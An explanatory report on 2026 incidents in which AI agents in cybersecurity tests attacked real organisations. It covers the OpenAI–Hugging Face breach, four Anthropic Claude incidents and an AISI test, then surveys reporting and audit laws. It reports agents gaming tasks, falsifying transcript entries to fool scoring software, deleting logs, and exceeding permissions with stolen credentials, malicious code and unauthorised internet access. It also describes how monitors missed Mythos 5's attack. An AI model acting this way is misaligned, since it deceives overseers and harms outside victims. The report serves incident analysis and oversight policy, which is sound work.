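- whether they took steps to conceal their actions
- whether they collaborated, and how
- whether the design of the test contributed to their behaviour

OpenAI asked for the last question. The agreement left out how well OpenAI's safeguards worked, how much damage was done, how well OpenAI responded, how the behaviour had arisen in training, and whether it was part of a wider pattern.

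The investigators planned to spend two days at OpenAI but spent six, because the company invited them back twice. They gathered more evidence on each visit and spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers. They took no payment, though OpenAI gave them free use of its models, worth about $400,000.

| Visit | Transcripts | Message board records | What the investigators could conclude |
|---|---|---|---|
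| 30–31 July | About 80, then about 200 more | About 150,000 entries, then 1.2 million | Little with confidence |
| 5–6 August | The same 285 or so | The same 1.2 million | How agents reasoned, but not how sophisticated their coordination was |
| 15–16 August | About 1,300 | The same 1.2 million | Who wrote most messages, how large projects developed, and that agents had falsified some entries |

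Most of the 1.2 million entries were fragments of files. After piecing these together, the investigators counted over 70,000 messages and files. The transcripts included the agents' written reasoning.

If the investigators had stopped after the planned two days, they would have reported without knowing that any agent had falsified its transcript.

### What the investigators lacked

The investigators could not query the main model, an unreleased research model that accounted for about 95% of the agents involved. OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it after the incident, and said its own researchers could not use it either. This was a sensible precaution, but it ruled out experiments such as replaying an agent's run with a solvable task to see whether the agent still cheated. The investigators therefore had to infer motives mainly from what the agents had written.

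The investigators also had no direct access to OpenAI's systems. They requested data, and OpenAI's staff extracted it. If a search had left out a group of agents, the investigators could have detected the gap only from the data they did receive.

The transcripts gave approximate start and end times but not the time of each action. The investigators found moments when an agent had seen the time, for instance by checking a clock, and estimated the times in between. To test the method, they hid about 139,000 known times one by one and estimated each from its neighbours. The typical error was 12 seconds, and 99.8% of estimates were within five minutes, but the worst was off by about nine hours. Known times tend to cluster, so the test is weak evidence of accuracy over long stretches without one. Three agents seemed to have falsified entries before another agent publicised a way to do it, but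 the investigators could not exclude a timing error.

The investigators also had no transcripts from the week after 13 July, when agents went on to compromise OpenAI's own infrastructure. The gap also affected the earlier evidence. OpenAI copied the message board on 20 July, a day after agents had gained administrator access to the system that hosted it. By then the agents could have edited or deleted old messages, although the investigators thought this unlikely.

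They saw only one transcript from the weeks before 7 July. OpenAI told them that it had switched to a fresh copy of the message-board software on 6 July, which erased the earlier messages from the live system. OpenAI also wrote in its own report that it had preserved the old system's storage, so some of those messages may still exist.

### Tracing 100 messages

The investigators needed to know how much of the agents' activity the transcripts covered. They could check the transcripts against the message board, which was a separate record of the same events. If the transcripts were complete, the author of every message on the board should appear among them. The refund example matched the agent's log against the payment processor's list in the same way.

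OpenAI had chosen the first 285 or so transcripts by searching for signs of the intrusion. The investigators drew 100 random messages from the board, of which 15 concerned the attack on Hugging Face, and traced only three of those 15 to their authors. OpenAI searched more thoroughly and traced six of the 15, or 40%, but with so few messages the true share could be anywhere from about 16% to 68%. OpenAI then repeated the test with around 300 messages about the attack and traced 25% of them, with a margin of error of about 5 percentage points. Allowing for authors that the search had missed, it estimated that the investigators had been working with roughly 30% of the relevant activity.

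For the third visit, on 15–16 August, OpenAI supplied 1,196 transcripts chosen by a simpler rule, which covered every ExploitGym run of the two models from 7 to 13 July that mentioned the board. The investigators drew another 100 messages and repeated the test:

| Result | Messages |
|---|---|
| Found the agent and the exact action that wrote the message | 93 |
| Found the agent but not the action | 6 |
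| Did not find the agent | 1 |

In most of the six partial matches, the agent's transcript ended too early or lost a section when its computing environment reset. The investigators concluded that the agents in their collection accounted for "well over 95%" of activity on the board, and that the transcripts captured a bit over 90% of it.

The sample supports the first figure slightly less firmly than "well over" suggests. If 5% of messages had come from missing agents, a random sample of 100 would still contain one such message or none about 4% of the time:

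0.95¹⁰⁰ + 100 × 0.05 × 0.95⁹⁹ ≈ 0.04

So the sample is good evidence that the share exceeds 95%, but not that it is 99%. For the second figure, 93 exact matches out of 100 imply a true share between about 86% and 97%. A separate estimate, based on the running time the resets erased, put that loss at 3% to 4% of activity, which is consistent with this range.

A random sample also gives every message the same weight. If one message in 1,000 revealed something crucial, a sample of 100 would miss them all about 90% of the time. The test could also find gaps only in activity that left a trace on this board. The same agents exchanged files on outside services and left messages elsewhere in OpenAI's software. OpenAI estimated that the main board held at least 95% of the messages within that software. The investigators' searches suggested that the agents did little relevant communication elsewhere,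 but the 100 sampled messages could not confirm this.

### Falsified entries

At least 96 transcripts, or about 7%, contained entries that agents had falsified. In one, the agent appears to run a command that should print "REAL", but the transcript shows "SPOOFTEST". The agent then notes in its reasoning that the trick worked. Every case the investigators found was a small, obvious test of this kind.

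The agents falsified entries in their transcripts to mislead the scoring software, which they wrongly expected to check the transcripts for cheating. They made no apparent attempt to disguise their reasoning, which made the falsified entries much easier to find. If an agent also falsified its reasoning, investigators would have far less evidence to work with.

The 7% figure is probably too low because the search that produced it missed several known cases, including one by the agent that had started the message board. Wijk and colleagues argue that if any agent had learned to falsify its transcript undetectably, they would expect to see attempts more sophisticated than the crude tests but still detectable, and they found none. The argument is reasonable, but it relies on searches that had already missed cruder falsifications.

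The investigators also looked for agents that had rewritten earlier parts of a transcript. Many agents tried, and some deleted log files they could reach, but these deletions had no effect because OpenAI recorded the transcripts separately. The investigators found no successful rewriting but could not rule it out.

Zhao's proof implies that the best check on a transcript is a record the agent cannot change. If an agent sent a command to Hugging Face, Hugging Face's server logs might show it arriving, regardless of what the transcript contained. The investigators relied on Hugging Face's published timeline for some technical details, but they did not do a line-by-line comparison with its logs.

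### Analysis by a model involved in the incident

Many of the transcripts were millions of tokens long (tokens are the short pieces of text that models process), so three people could not read them in six days. The three gave most of the work to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, which also powered the other 5% or so of the agents in the incident.

These analysis agents wrote well over a thousand pages and made mistakes that took time to discover. One agent left a large amount of data out of a draft chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. The analysis agents also tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agent they were reading about. When an agent used stolen credentials to submit malicious code under an innocent description, they did not plainly call this deceptive. The investigators saw no sign that GPT-5.6 Sol had lied to them, but weren't confident they would have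 detected it.

The risk is greater for findings that something never happened, because they are harder to check than a finding that an agent wrote a certain message, which a person can confirm by opening the transcript at that point. The investigators searched all the transcripts for agents that had considered warning a human about the hacking. The search produced ten possible cases, of which three to six were real, and none of those agents gave a warning. If the model's search had missed a real warning, the investigators would probably never have known.

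A second search with another developer's model would have been a useful check. OpenAI might not have wanted to send the transcripts to a competitor, but it could have run a model with downloadable weights on its own computers.

### What the two companies' accounts added

OpenAI published its own report on 26 August, the same day as the investigators. It covers the months before the attack and the week after it, including three warnings that came before the attack:

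- Around 26 May, an internal team saw an agent using an earlier message board and reaching the internet without permission.
- On 27 June, a monitoring tool flagged suspicious network activity. Staff linked it to ExploitGym and the message board, but the on-call team advised that they didn't need to stop the test.
- On 5 July, after an outage, staff found that agents had taken administrator control of the software behind the board. OpenAI paused a number of tests while it investigated and replaced the software, then resumed testing on 7 July.

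OpenAI acknowledges some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". It also says the monitoring it has since installed would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. The investigators did not see OpenAI's report before publication, and their remit did not include checking its claims. Readers therefore have only OpenAI's word on how it handled the warnings and whether its new monitoring would have worked.

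The accounts differ on some details. The investigators write that an agent found two working Hugging Face credentials on the morning of 10 July, while OpenAI counts 14. Both could be right if the agent posted two at first and the rest later, but neither report explains the difference.

Hugging Face noticed the intrusion from its own records. It locked the agents out on 13 July and announced the breach on 16 July, before OpenAI knew that its agents were responsible. The next day, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the breach had affected OpenAI's data.

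An internal alert on 19 July led OpenAI's staff to files that the agents had stored on an outside service. The files included Hugging Face credentials, so OpenAI contacted the company again. Hugging Face replied that it had already replaced two of those credentials because of the breach. Its investigation had also found the name of an OpenAI server and the same outside storage account. These matches between separately kept records connected the two cases. OpenAI disclosed its role on 21 July. Whether any law required it to report the breach is a separate question.

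*OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) compares the companies' reports. Hugging Face's report, from 29 July, includes lines of code and evidence from its systems. OpenAI's is almost entirely prose and omits the messages agents left for one another and the exact prompt they received. The investigators summarise the instructions, which told agents to use one specified flaw and warned that any other approach would fail. But without the exact wording, readers can't judge how clearly OpenAI set the limits.

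OpenAI's report helps answer the investigators' last question, about the design of the test. According to Forlini, OpenAI found that 93% of the tasks discussed on the board were among the hardest 22%. This supports the view that impossible tasks drove much of the cheating.

### The restrictions and METR's defence

OpenAI chose the dates and could remove any non-public information from the investigators' report. The investigators' private version had more than 100 verbatim excerpts of the agents' reasoning. OpenAI allowed them to publish 30, and they paraphrased others. OpenAI also commented on the drafts, and the investigators changed some of the structure, emphasis and tone in response.

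The limits on scope weakened the investigation more than the redactions did. The alert of 27 June fell within the agreed dates, but the investigators could not assess how OpenAI had handled it because none of the seven questions covered the company's response. Their report therefore describes the agents' behaviour in great detail but includes little about why OpenAI did not stop them sooner.

One redaction concerned how OpenAI had trained and used the main model. OpenAI's own report discloses that the training encouraged persistence and collaboration between agents. That could help explain why the agents cooperated so readily, a question the investigators had no mandate to pursue.

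Wijk and colleagues defend the exercise as "an excellent precedent". OpenAI brought them in during its own inquiry, answered their questions and provided more data on request. As in the four-company pilot, they admit that wanting to keep companies willing to cooperate affected the wording and redactions, but they stand by their conclusions.

The defence is persuasive about access to data. When the investigators found that most of the relevant activity was missing, OpenAI confirmed this with a larger sample and supplied nearly all of what was missing. But this could not help answer the questions that the agreement had ruled out.

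### Anthropic's first search and what it missed

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to look for similar cases in its own cybersecurity tests. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the company reviewed 141,006 runs and found three incidents in which Claude models broke into real organisations' systems. All three took place in environments built by an outside partner, Irregular. The prompts told Claude it had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open.

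In August, while assembling transcripts for METR to examine, Anthropic staff found a set that the first search had missed. These transcripts also came from tests with internet access, and they contained a fourth incident, from January 2026. In its September assessment, Anthropic said it had used AI agents to find the relevant transcripts because there were so many to search and it wanted to disclose the incidents quickly.

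The first search failed in selecting which transcripts to examine. It covered 141,006 runs, but a reader could not tell from that total whether it included every relevant run. To judge a search like this, an evaluator needs to compare the list of transcripts searched with a list of all the tests run, taken from a source such as billing or scheduling records.

Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, including many from training and from tests unrelated to cybersecurity. An automated scan flagged 9.2 million of them, or about 2%, for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and Claude reviewed those. The search found the same four incidents and no others as serious.

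This makes it much less likely that Anthropic overlooked another large group of transcripts. It is weaker evidence of how many incidents the search would recognise. A method that detects only half of such incidents would still find four out of four about 6% of the time (0.5⁴). Anthropic also knew about all four when it built the wider search, so they were not a fair test. As with the search of the contractors' chats, planting known cases would have given a better estimate of the detection rate.

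### What Claude believed

In July, Anthropic told the public that Claude had attacked real systems because it believed they were part of the simulation. The evidence was that Claude repeatedly said so in its written reasoning. In September, Anthropic withdrew this explanation and said it should not have made such strong claims based only on what Claude had said.

Anthropic had changed its mind after experiments with the models. In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 had published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real systems. Anthropic restarted the model from various points in that transcript and edited the evidence to make it clearer that the internet was real. The model continued attacking much as before, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic also showed individual results from the transcript to fresh copies of the model, without the preceding context.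 These copies were much more likely to recognise a real system than the original had been during the incident. Anthropic concluded that the model's reasoning was biased in favour of continuing its task.

METR and Redwood could not run such experiments on OpenAI's main model, so their account of its motives is less certain. Anthropic's tests also showed that an agent's reasoning can mislead another AI system that reads it. When Anthropic ran its new monitors for sabotage and recklessness on the old transcripts, they missed the Mythos 5 incident because they accepted the model's reasoning that nothing was real. GPT-5.6 Sol had a similar weakness when it analysed OpenAI's transcripts.

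METR was due to investigate all four Anthropic incidents under an agreement broader than its agreement with OpenAI. The investigation would last at least eight weeks, METR could see transcripts from outside the incident periods, and Anthropic's staff could share confidential information. Anthropic has published the transcript of the Mythos 5 incident, so outsiders can check the company's interpretation of that incident.

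### Victims who had not noticed

By the end of July, Anthropic had reached two of the three organisations in its first report and was still trying to reach the third. Neither of the two had detected the intrusion, although one of the three incidents had exposed several hundred rows of data from a working database. By September, Anthropic had notified everyone affected. If it had not searched its own transcripts, they might never have found out.

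Hugging Face noticed an attack by hundreds of agents, but the Anthropic incidents each involved a single agent at a time, often using basic techniques, which can be harder to notice. As with the Dutch passport photo checker, a lack of complaints is therefore weak evidence that a system stayed within bounds.

An organisation can also detect part of an incident without knowing its cause. Mythos 5 published its malicious package on a registry that automatically removed it after about an hour. The registry's records could show when the package was published and removed, but its staff had to learn about the incident behind it from Anthropic.

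### The UK AI Security Institute's own test

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, independently observed similar behaviour. On 28 July, its security team noticed unusual data transfers leaving its research systems during a cybersecurity test. AISI contained the incident within about an hour of discovering it. According to AISI's technical paper (quoted in Willison, 2026), the activity had begun on 25 July, so the agents had been active for up to three days.

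AISI found 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations in 10 of 122 runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and GPT-5.6 Sol took two (Schneier, 2026, *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges*). AISI knew of no resulting harm. In one case, the evidence came from the targeted developer, who had refused an agent's malicious code (iTnews, *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*).

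Because AISI ran the test, it had its own transcripts and network records and did not need them from either developer. It could also report that unauthorised actions occurred in about 8% of runs. An evaluator would need the number of runs for each model to compare the two. The 8% rate applies only to this test, in which, as Anthropic points out, Mythos 5 had internet access by design and no cyber safeguards. AISI has since searched around 40,000 of its older transcripts for similar behaviour.

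### The records that investigators of AI agents need

*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) proposed a list of such records a year before these incidents. It divides the causes of incidents into three groups: the system itself, including its training; the context in which it runs; and its errors of understanding or reasoning. All three seem to have contributed to the incident at OpenAI. The company had trained its model to be persistent, the test included impossible tasks, and the agents wrongly believed that the scoring software would read their transcripts.

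To work out which causes mattered, the authors want investigators to have three kinds of information.

| Information | What it helps to explain | What METR and Redwood received from OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Activity logs, including prompts and written reasoning | What the agent did and the reasons it gave | About 1,300 transcripts, with small gaps and no times for individual actions |
| Documentation of the system, and access to it | Whether training or design contributed, and how the agent behaves when conditions change | Limited background on the main model, and no access to it |
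| Information about the agent's tools | What the agent could reach, and what else may have recorded its actions | A copy of the message board, and answers from staff |

Ezell and colleagues recommend that developers and operators keep this information and give it to investigators on request. They need to start keeping it before anyone suspects an incident. Anthropic discovered in August that one of its models had attacked a real organisation in January, and it could do so only because it still had the transcripts.

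## What frontier AI laws and pledges require companies to hand over

OpenAI voluntarily let outsiders investigate the July breach, and it could limit the questions they asked. Some US states now require large AI developers to disclose certain records about their most capable models. California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), in force since January 2026, was the first such law, and New York and Illinois have followed it closely. But California officials concluded that OpenAI did not have to report the breach to them.

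SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), covers developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, but most of its duties apply only to "large" developers, which have yearly revenue above $500 million. The law concerns catastrophic risk, meaning a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in one incident. The risk counts only if the model would contribute by giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading control.

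The required records are therefore almost entirely about boundaries. A developer can comply in full without showing that its model does anything well.

### What developers publish in California

A large developer must publish a frontier AI framework that explains how it assesses and limits catastrophic risk. The framework covers the thresholds at which the company considers a model dangerous, the safeguards it then applies, how it protects unreleased models from theft, and the risks of using models inside the company. The company must review the framework every year and, if it makes an important change, publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

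Under SB 53, a company writes its own framework but must then follow it, and each violation can cost it up to $1 million. This gives the company a reason to promise little, because a promise to consult experts "where appropriate" is almost impossible to break, unlike a promise to have outsiders test every model. The framework must describe the company's approach to outside assessment, but the law doesn't require the company to hire an assessor.

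The second public document is a transparency report, which a developer must publish when it releases a new or substantially modified frontier model. It lists the intended uses and any general restrictions on use. Large developers must also summarize their risk assessments and the results, and state the extent to which outside evaluators took part. The reviewers of Google DeepMind's safety case had more detail than these summaries must contain, but still couldn't tell exactly which system the case covered.

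A developer must provide this report only when it makes a model available to others for ordinary use. Lending the model to an evaluator or using it in-house doesn't trigger the requirement. The unreleased model behind most of the July attack therefore needed no transparency report.

Developers may redact these documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. As far as those concerns allow, they must describe the kind of information they removed and justify its removal. They must also keep the original for five years. If the state sued over a misleading document, its lawyers could ask for the redacted text.

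### What only the state receives

Large developers also send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. These summaries are due every three months, or on another reasonable schedule the developer chooses. They are the only routine reports under SB 53 that cover unreleased models.

The word "any" weakens this duty. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) warns that if a company has to report only the assessments it carries out, and no law sets a minimum for them, it has an incentive to assess less. In California, a developer's framework must describe how the developer assesses internal use. This limits the problem, but the developer writes the framework itself.

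Developers must report a "critical safety incident" to the same emergency office within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The report to the office needs to give only the date, the reason the incident qualifies, a short description, and whether the incident involved internal use. The public can also report incidents, but the office doesn't have to review those reports.

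The 15-day reporting period starts when the developer discovers the incident, so a company that never searches its transcripts might never have to report an attack by its models. Federal crash reporting for driverless cars is stricter, because an unverified news story is enough to start the reporting period.

Incident reports and internal-use summaries are exempt from California's public records law. From January 2027 the emergency office will give the governor and legislature a yearly report on incidents, with the details anonymised and combined.

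### Staff who report dangers

AI Safety Newsletter's *California’s SB-53 Passes the Legislature* says the state will have to rely on whistleblowers to learn whether companies comply. SB 53 forbids developers to punish or silence a "covered employee", someone whose job includes assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. The protection applies if the employee has reasonable cause to believe that the company has violated the law's transparency rules or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk.

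The protection covers reports to the state attorney general, federal authorities, and managers or colleagues who can deal with the problem. The list omits journalists and outside evaluators such as METR. Large developers must also offer these employees an anonymous internal channel, update them monthly on their reports, and show the reports to directors every quarter. If an employee shows that speaking up contributed to a dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the person anyway.

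Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, reports that late amendments to SB 53 narrowed who qualifies for its whistleblower protection. Suppose a network engineer sees AI agents reaching the internet during a test, and a manager decides to continue the test. If the engineer's job doesn't include managing such risks, SB 53's protection doesn't apply. An older California law protects any employee who reports a violation of law, but a dangerous test may be legal.

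### Who checks the records

SB 53 doesn't require anyone to verify what developers publish or submit. The emergency office must review developers' incident reports, but the law doesn't let it demand the underlying logs. *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), by ARI, an advocacy group that wants stronger rules, argues that enforcement will depend on media reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the committee that oversees AI, said in August 2026 that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying", according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local.

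The law forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the developer made them in good faith and they were reasonable at the time. That should discourage outright lies, but the attorney general can act only after someone discovers that a statement is false.

### Why the Hugging Face breach did not trigger a report

SB 53 counts four kinds of event as critical safety incidents:

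- unauthorised access to, changes to or theft of a frontier model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), resulting in death or injury
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised
- loss of control of a frontier model, causing death or injury
- a model's use of deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert its controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to elicit this, in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk

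The breach injured nobody, which rules out the first and third. A cyberattack by agents without human oversight is the kind of event the second covers, but the damage was far below 50 casualties or $1 billion. That leaves the fourth, which requires no injury, but the incident must meet all of its several conditions.

The agents' behaviour has to be deceptive. When Arnold and Llerena examined this in July, public accounts didn't show whether the agents had tried to hide what they were doing. The outside investigators later discovered that agents had falsified transcripts to fool the scoring software. That is much better evidence of deception, although a lawyer could argue that cheating on a score is different from evading the company's monitoring.

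The breach also has to occur outside a test designed to elicit the deception. This exclusion is narrower than the one Mission Local describes, which covers evaluations in general. OpenAI designed its test to measure hacking in a sandbox, not to see whether agents would deceive the company, so the breach probably meets this condition.

The last condition, a material increase in catastrophic risk, is the hardest to meet. Arnold and Llerena reason that hacking skill makes an agent's actions more consequential, but so do most improvements in AI, and a breach that does little damage is far less serious than a disaster that kills 50 people. One could argue in response that hundreds of agents cooperating in a real attack is a sign of greater danger. The statute doesn't define "materially", so it is uncertain whether the condition was met, though Arnold and Llerena think it arguably was not.

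The state agreed. Mission Local reports that Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the emergency office, told a legislative hearing on 10 August that the breach "did not meet the threshold". The investigators published their evidence of falsified transcripts 16 days later. Arnold and Llerena point out that deciding whether an incident meets these conditions often requires information that only a report would provide.

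In this case, a duty to report would have added little. OpenAI told the public two days after learning that its agents were responsible, well inside the 15-day deadline, and the state's short form would have contained less than OpenAI volunteered. A duty to report matters more when a company stays silent. Mission Local mentions a May incident in which OpenAI agents hijacked a German website. Reuters revealed it months later, and SB 53 didn't cover it either.

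In August, OpenAI asked California to extend the law to models in training or evaluation, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. Its proposed definition covers conduct that could bypass a third party's security and compromise its confidential information. The theft of Hugging Face's private code would qualify without proof of deception or a risk of mass death. Arnold and Llerena would go further and require companies to report unexpected or dangerous abilities and failed safeguards, even if nobody outside the company was affected. They would allow more time to report incidents that need no urgent response, so that staff could contain the problem first.

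### New York, Illinois and the EU

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It uses California's size thresholds and requires much the same framework and transparency reports as California does, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Once the Act is in effect, developers must report an incident to a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services within 72 hours of learning enough to reasonably believe that it has occurred.

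The RAISE Act defines a critical safety incident the same way California's law does, as Arnold and Llerena note, so a breach like the one in July might not count under New York's law either. But New York's new office can write regulations that require more, including further information after an incident. California's emergency office can make rules only to accept equivalent federal reporting in place of the state's. A California developer also chooses its own alternative schedule for the internal-use summaries, whereas New York's office must agree to one, according to wording reproduced in IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)*.

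Illinois is the first state to require outside audits of frontier developers. Its SB 315 requires each large developer to hire an independent auditor every year from 2028, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). The auditor examines whether the developer complied with the act and how well its internal controls work. The audit report must explain every deviation and recommend improvements. The developer then has 30 days to publish a redacted copy with a summary and send it to the state's emergency management agency and attorney general. The developer must keep the report for the life of the model plus five years.

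Such an audit checks whether a company kept its own commitments, not whether its system is safe. Suppose one company promises to run ten specific tests before each release and runs nine, while another promises only "suitable testing" and runs two. The audit will list a deviation for the first company and may find none for the second. An auditor who judged both against a common standard would probably rate the first company higher.

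The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) is voluntary, but developers that sign it can use it to show that they meet the AI Act's duties for general-purpose models. These duties have applied since August 2025 and are separate from the postponed rules for high-risk systems. Developers of the most capable models send the EU's AI Office a safety framework and a report on each model. They also report a serious cybersecurity breach within five days, whether or not anyone is hurt.

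The code also calls for outside evaluators to have "appropriate" access. An evaluator might take this to mean the model's internal values and written reasoning, while a company might offer a chat window and a list of test results.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 | EU code of practice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Status in December 2026 | In force | Starts 1 January 2027 | Starts 1 January 2027; framework and audits from 2028 | In use; voluntary |
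| Public documents | Framework; report at each release | Framework; report at each release | Framework; report at each release; redacted audit | Summaries where needed |
| Main confidential reports | Incidents; internal-use summaries every three months | Incidents; internal-use summaries every three months | Incidents | Framework, model reports and incidents |
| Recipient of reports | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency management agency and attorney general | AI Office |
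| Normal incident deadline | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| Outside check | None required | None required | Yearly audit | Evaluation in many cases, with "appropriate" access |

California has so far regulated AI auditors without requiring frontier companies to hire them. In September 2026 Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 813, which leads to standards for independent verification organisations, and AB 1405, which creates a register of AI auditors. Only registered auditors may offer or conduct an AI audit, according to the Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*. Virginia has only ordered a study of how to license auditors.

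In November, a state report recommended compulsory independent testing at every stage of a model's development and wider incident reporting (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). Under its recommendations, the state could also order a company to shut down a model in an emergency. According to Mowshowitz's *RTFB* (2026), Bauer-Kahan introduced a bill on 7 December that would place evaluators inside companies and strengthen enforcement of SB 53. Neither the recommendations nor the bill has become law yet.

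### Federal proposals and the December pledge

The United States has no comprehensive federal AI law. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) compares three proposals in Congress. Each would create a regulator within the Commerce Department that could block dangerous models, and each would leave stronger state laws in place.

- The FRONTIER Act, from Representative Lori Trahan, sets no binding federal safety standards.
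- The MONITOR Act, from Senator Adam Schiff, would require developers to obtain approval before they release an advanced model.
- The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside AI companies, although most of its measures would start only after 18 months.

Another draft bill, the bipartisan Great American AI Act, would, for three years, override state laws that specifically regulate AI model development, according to Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026). Its sponsors had not formally introduced it by early December.

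The White House has relied on voluntary promises. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed an accord with the administration in September and agreed on its first deadlines in December. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) lists these deadlines. By 31 December, each company will hire an external auditor, form an internal team to monitor model safety, and announce a timeline for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027, it will have minimum internal standards for those controls and aim to convene an independent board committee to review compliance.

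The pledge sets no deadline for the auditors to finish. The list of deadlines also doesn't specify which models they will examine, what records they can see, whether the company can edit their findings, or who will read those findings. A company could meet the December deadline by signing a contract for a short review of its written policies. The order of the dates is also awkward, because the auditor arrives a month before the company must have the standards that the auditor might check.

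Even so, the pledge could produce outside reviews two years before the first Illinois audit reports are likely to appear. To judge those outside reviews, readers would need at least the scope of the reviewer's contract and a statement of what the company withheld, as METR provides with its reviews.

### Who should see the evidence

More than 200 AI researchers and evaluators signed a letter in September calling for standards for independent evaluators, according to *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (Johnson, 2026). Supporters of outside reviews still disagree about how much of the evidence the public should see.

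Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026), in the Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify*, defend the general design of SB 53. They write that governments that regulate too early may lock in rules that don't work, while those that wait may leave people exposed to serious harm. To address both risks, SB 53 lets companies design their own safety practices, requires them to disclose evidence, and gives the state a role in verifying their claims. They also say California must strengthen its evaluators and make sure it receives enough information about serious incidents. Some contributors have since joined Anthropic, OpenAI or California's emergency office, so readers may want to compare their views with those of people who have no stake in the law.

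Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow* argues for limited disclosure, saying that SB 53 leaves room for experimentation because its rules are built around demonstrated risks instead of hypothetical ones. The July breach is a problem for this argument because it was a demonstrated harm, and the law produced no report about it.

Publication's main advantage is that people with no legal right to a company's files can examine its claims. After the July breach, outside researchers and staff at rival companies quickly asked how secure the sandbox had been, what instructions the agents had received and how long OpenAI had taken to notice. Arnold and Llerena say this public discussion made the later investigation more likely to succeed. Publication can also help other companies with the same weakness learn of it before anyone exploits it.

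Publishing reports in full could expose trade secrets, personal data or a way around a safeguard. It may also make companies less candid. Anthropic told METR more about the pace of its research in its private August report than it disclosed in the public version. If the company had expected to publish everything, it might have left the more revealing estimate out of both versions.

Giving the evidence only to a regulator avoids some of these problems. California's legislature justified its secrecy rules by noting that incident reports could contain information that threatens public safety or hampers the response to an incident. A regulator can also compare companies and require changes, which most readers can't. But it needs staff who can recognise a problem. New York City's consumer department, for example, missed most of the potential violations that state auditors later found among the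 same employers.

Arnold and Llerena also worry that reports will stay with an agency that lacks the authority to act on them. SB 53 lets the state pass incident reports to the legislature and the federal government, but it doesn't list the internal-use summaries among the documents that may be shared. New York's office will be able to share both with other government agencies.

A company could instead show the evidence only to an auditor, who then publishes a verdict. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, describe companies' reluctance to open their models because of trade secrets and privacy. A company may be more willing to show evidence to a few specialists bound by confidentiality than to release it publicly. METR worked roughly this way at Anthropic in the autumn and saw far more than any of these laws would have made public.

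The public then has to trust the auditor, whom the company usually chooses and often pays. The Transparency Coalition compares AI auditors to accounting firms, which risk their reputations when they approve a client's accounts, and cites Arthur Andersen, which collapsed after approving the books of the energy company Enron. But an auditor's reputation suffers only after someone else uncovers the failure. Financial auditors also follow common standards, which California is only beginning to draft for AI.

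Illinois will combine the three approaches by requiring an audit of the company, a report to the state and a redacted copy for the public. The auditor must explain each deviation, but nobody will know how much of those explanations companies redact until the first reports come out.

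## Experiments on how much access and data an auditor needs

Rules on outside evaluation, such as the EU's code of practice, leave open how much access an evaluator should have. Researchers have begun to measure what an auditor gains from seeing inside a model, and whether more data or computing power can make up for a lack of access. The results depend heavily on what the auditor is looking for.

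### What each level of access reveals

Suppose an auditor asks a language model whether Bishkek, the capital of Kyrgyzstan, is a city, and the model replies that it is a traditional Kyrgyz dish. With black-box access, the auditor sees only this reply and perhaps the model's written reasoning, so the auditor can't tell whether the false reply is a mistake or a lie.

Grey-box access lets the auditor see some of the model's internal values. The auditor might see the probability of each word in the reply and find that the correct answer was almost as likely as the one given. White-box access lets the auditor see all the internal values, including those in the hidden layers, the stages of calculation between the question and the answer. The auditor could then compare the values that produced this reply with those that produced known lies and known mistakes.

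*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) uses this division and also counts the right to train a model further as a form of access. An evaluator with grey-box access can train the model on their own examples, which may reveal abilities that ordinary questions don't.

### A simulated auditor

Goyal and colleagues replaced the human auditor with a probe, a small neural network that they trained to do one audit task. They varied three resources:

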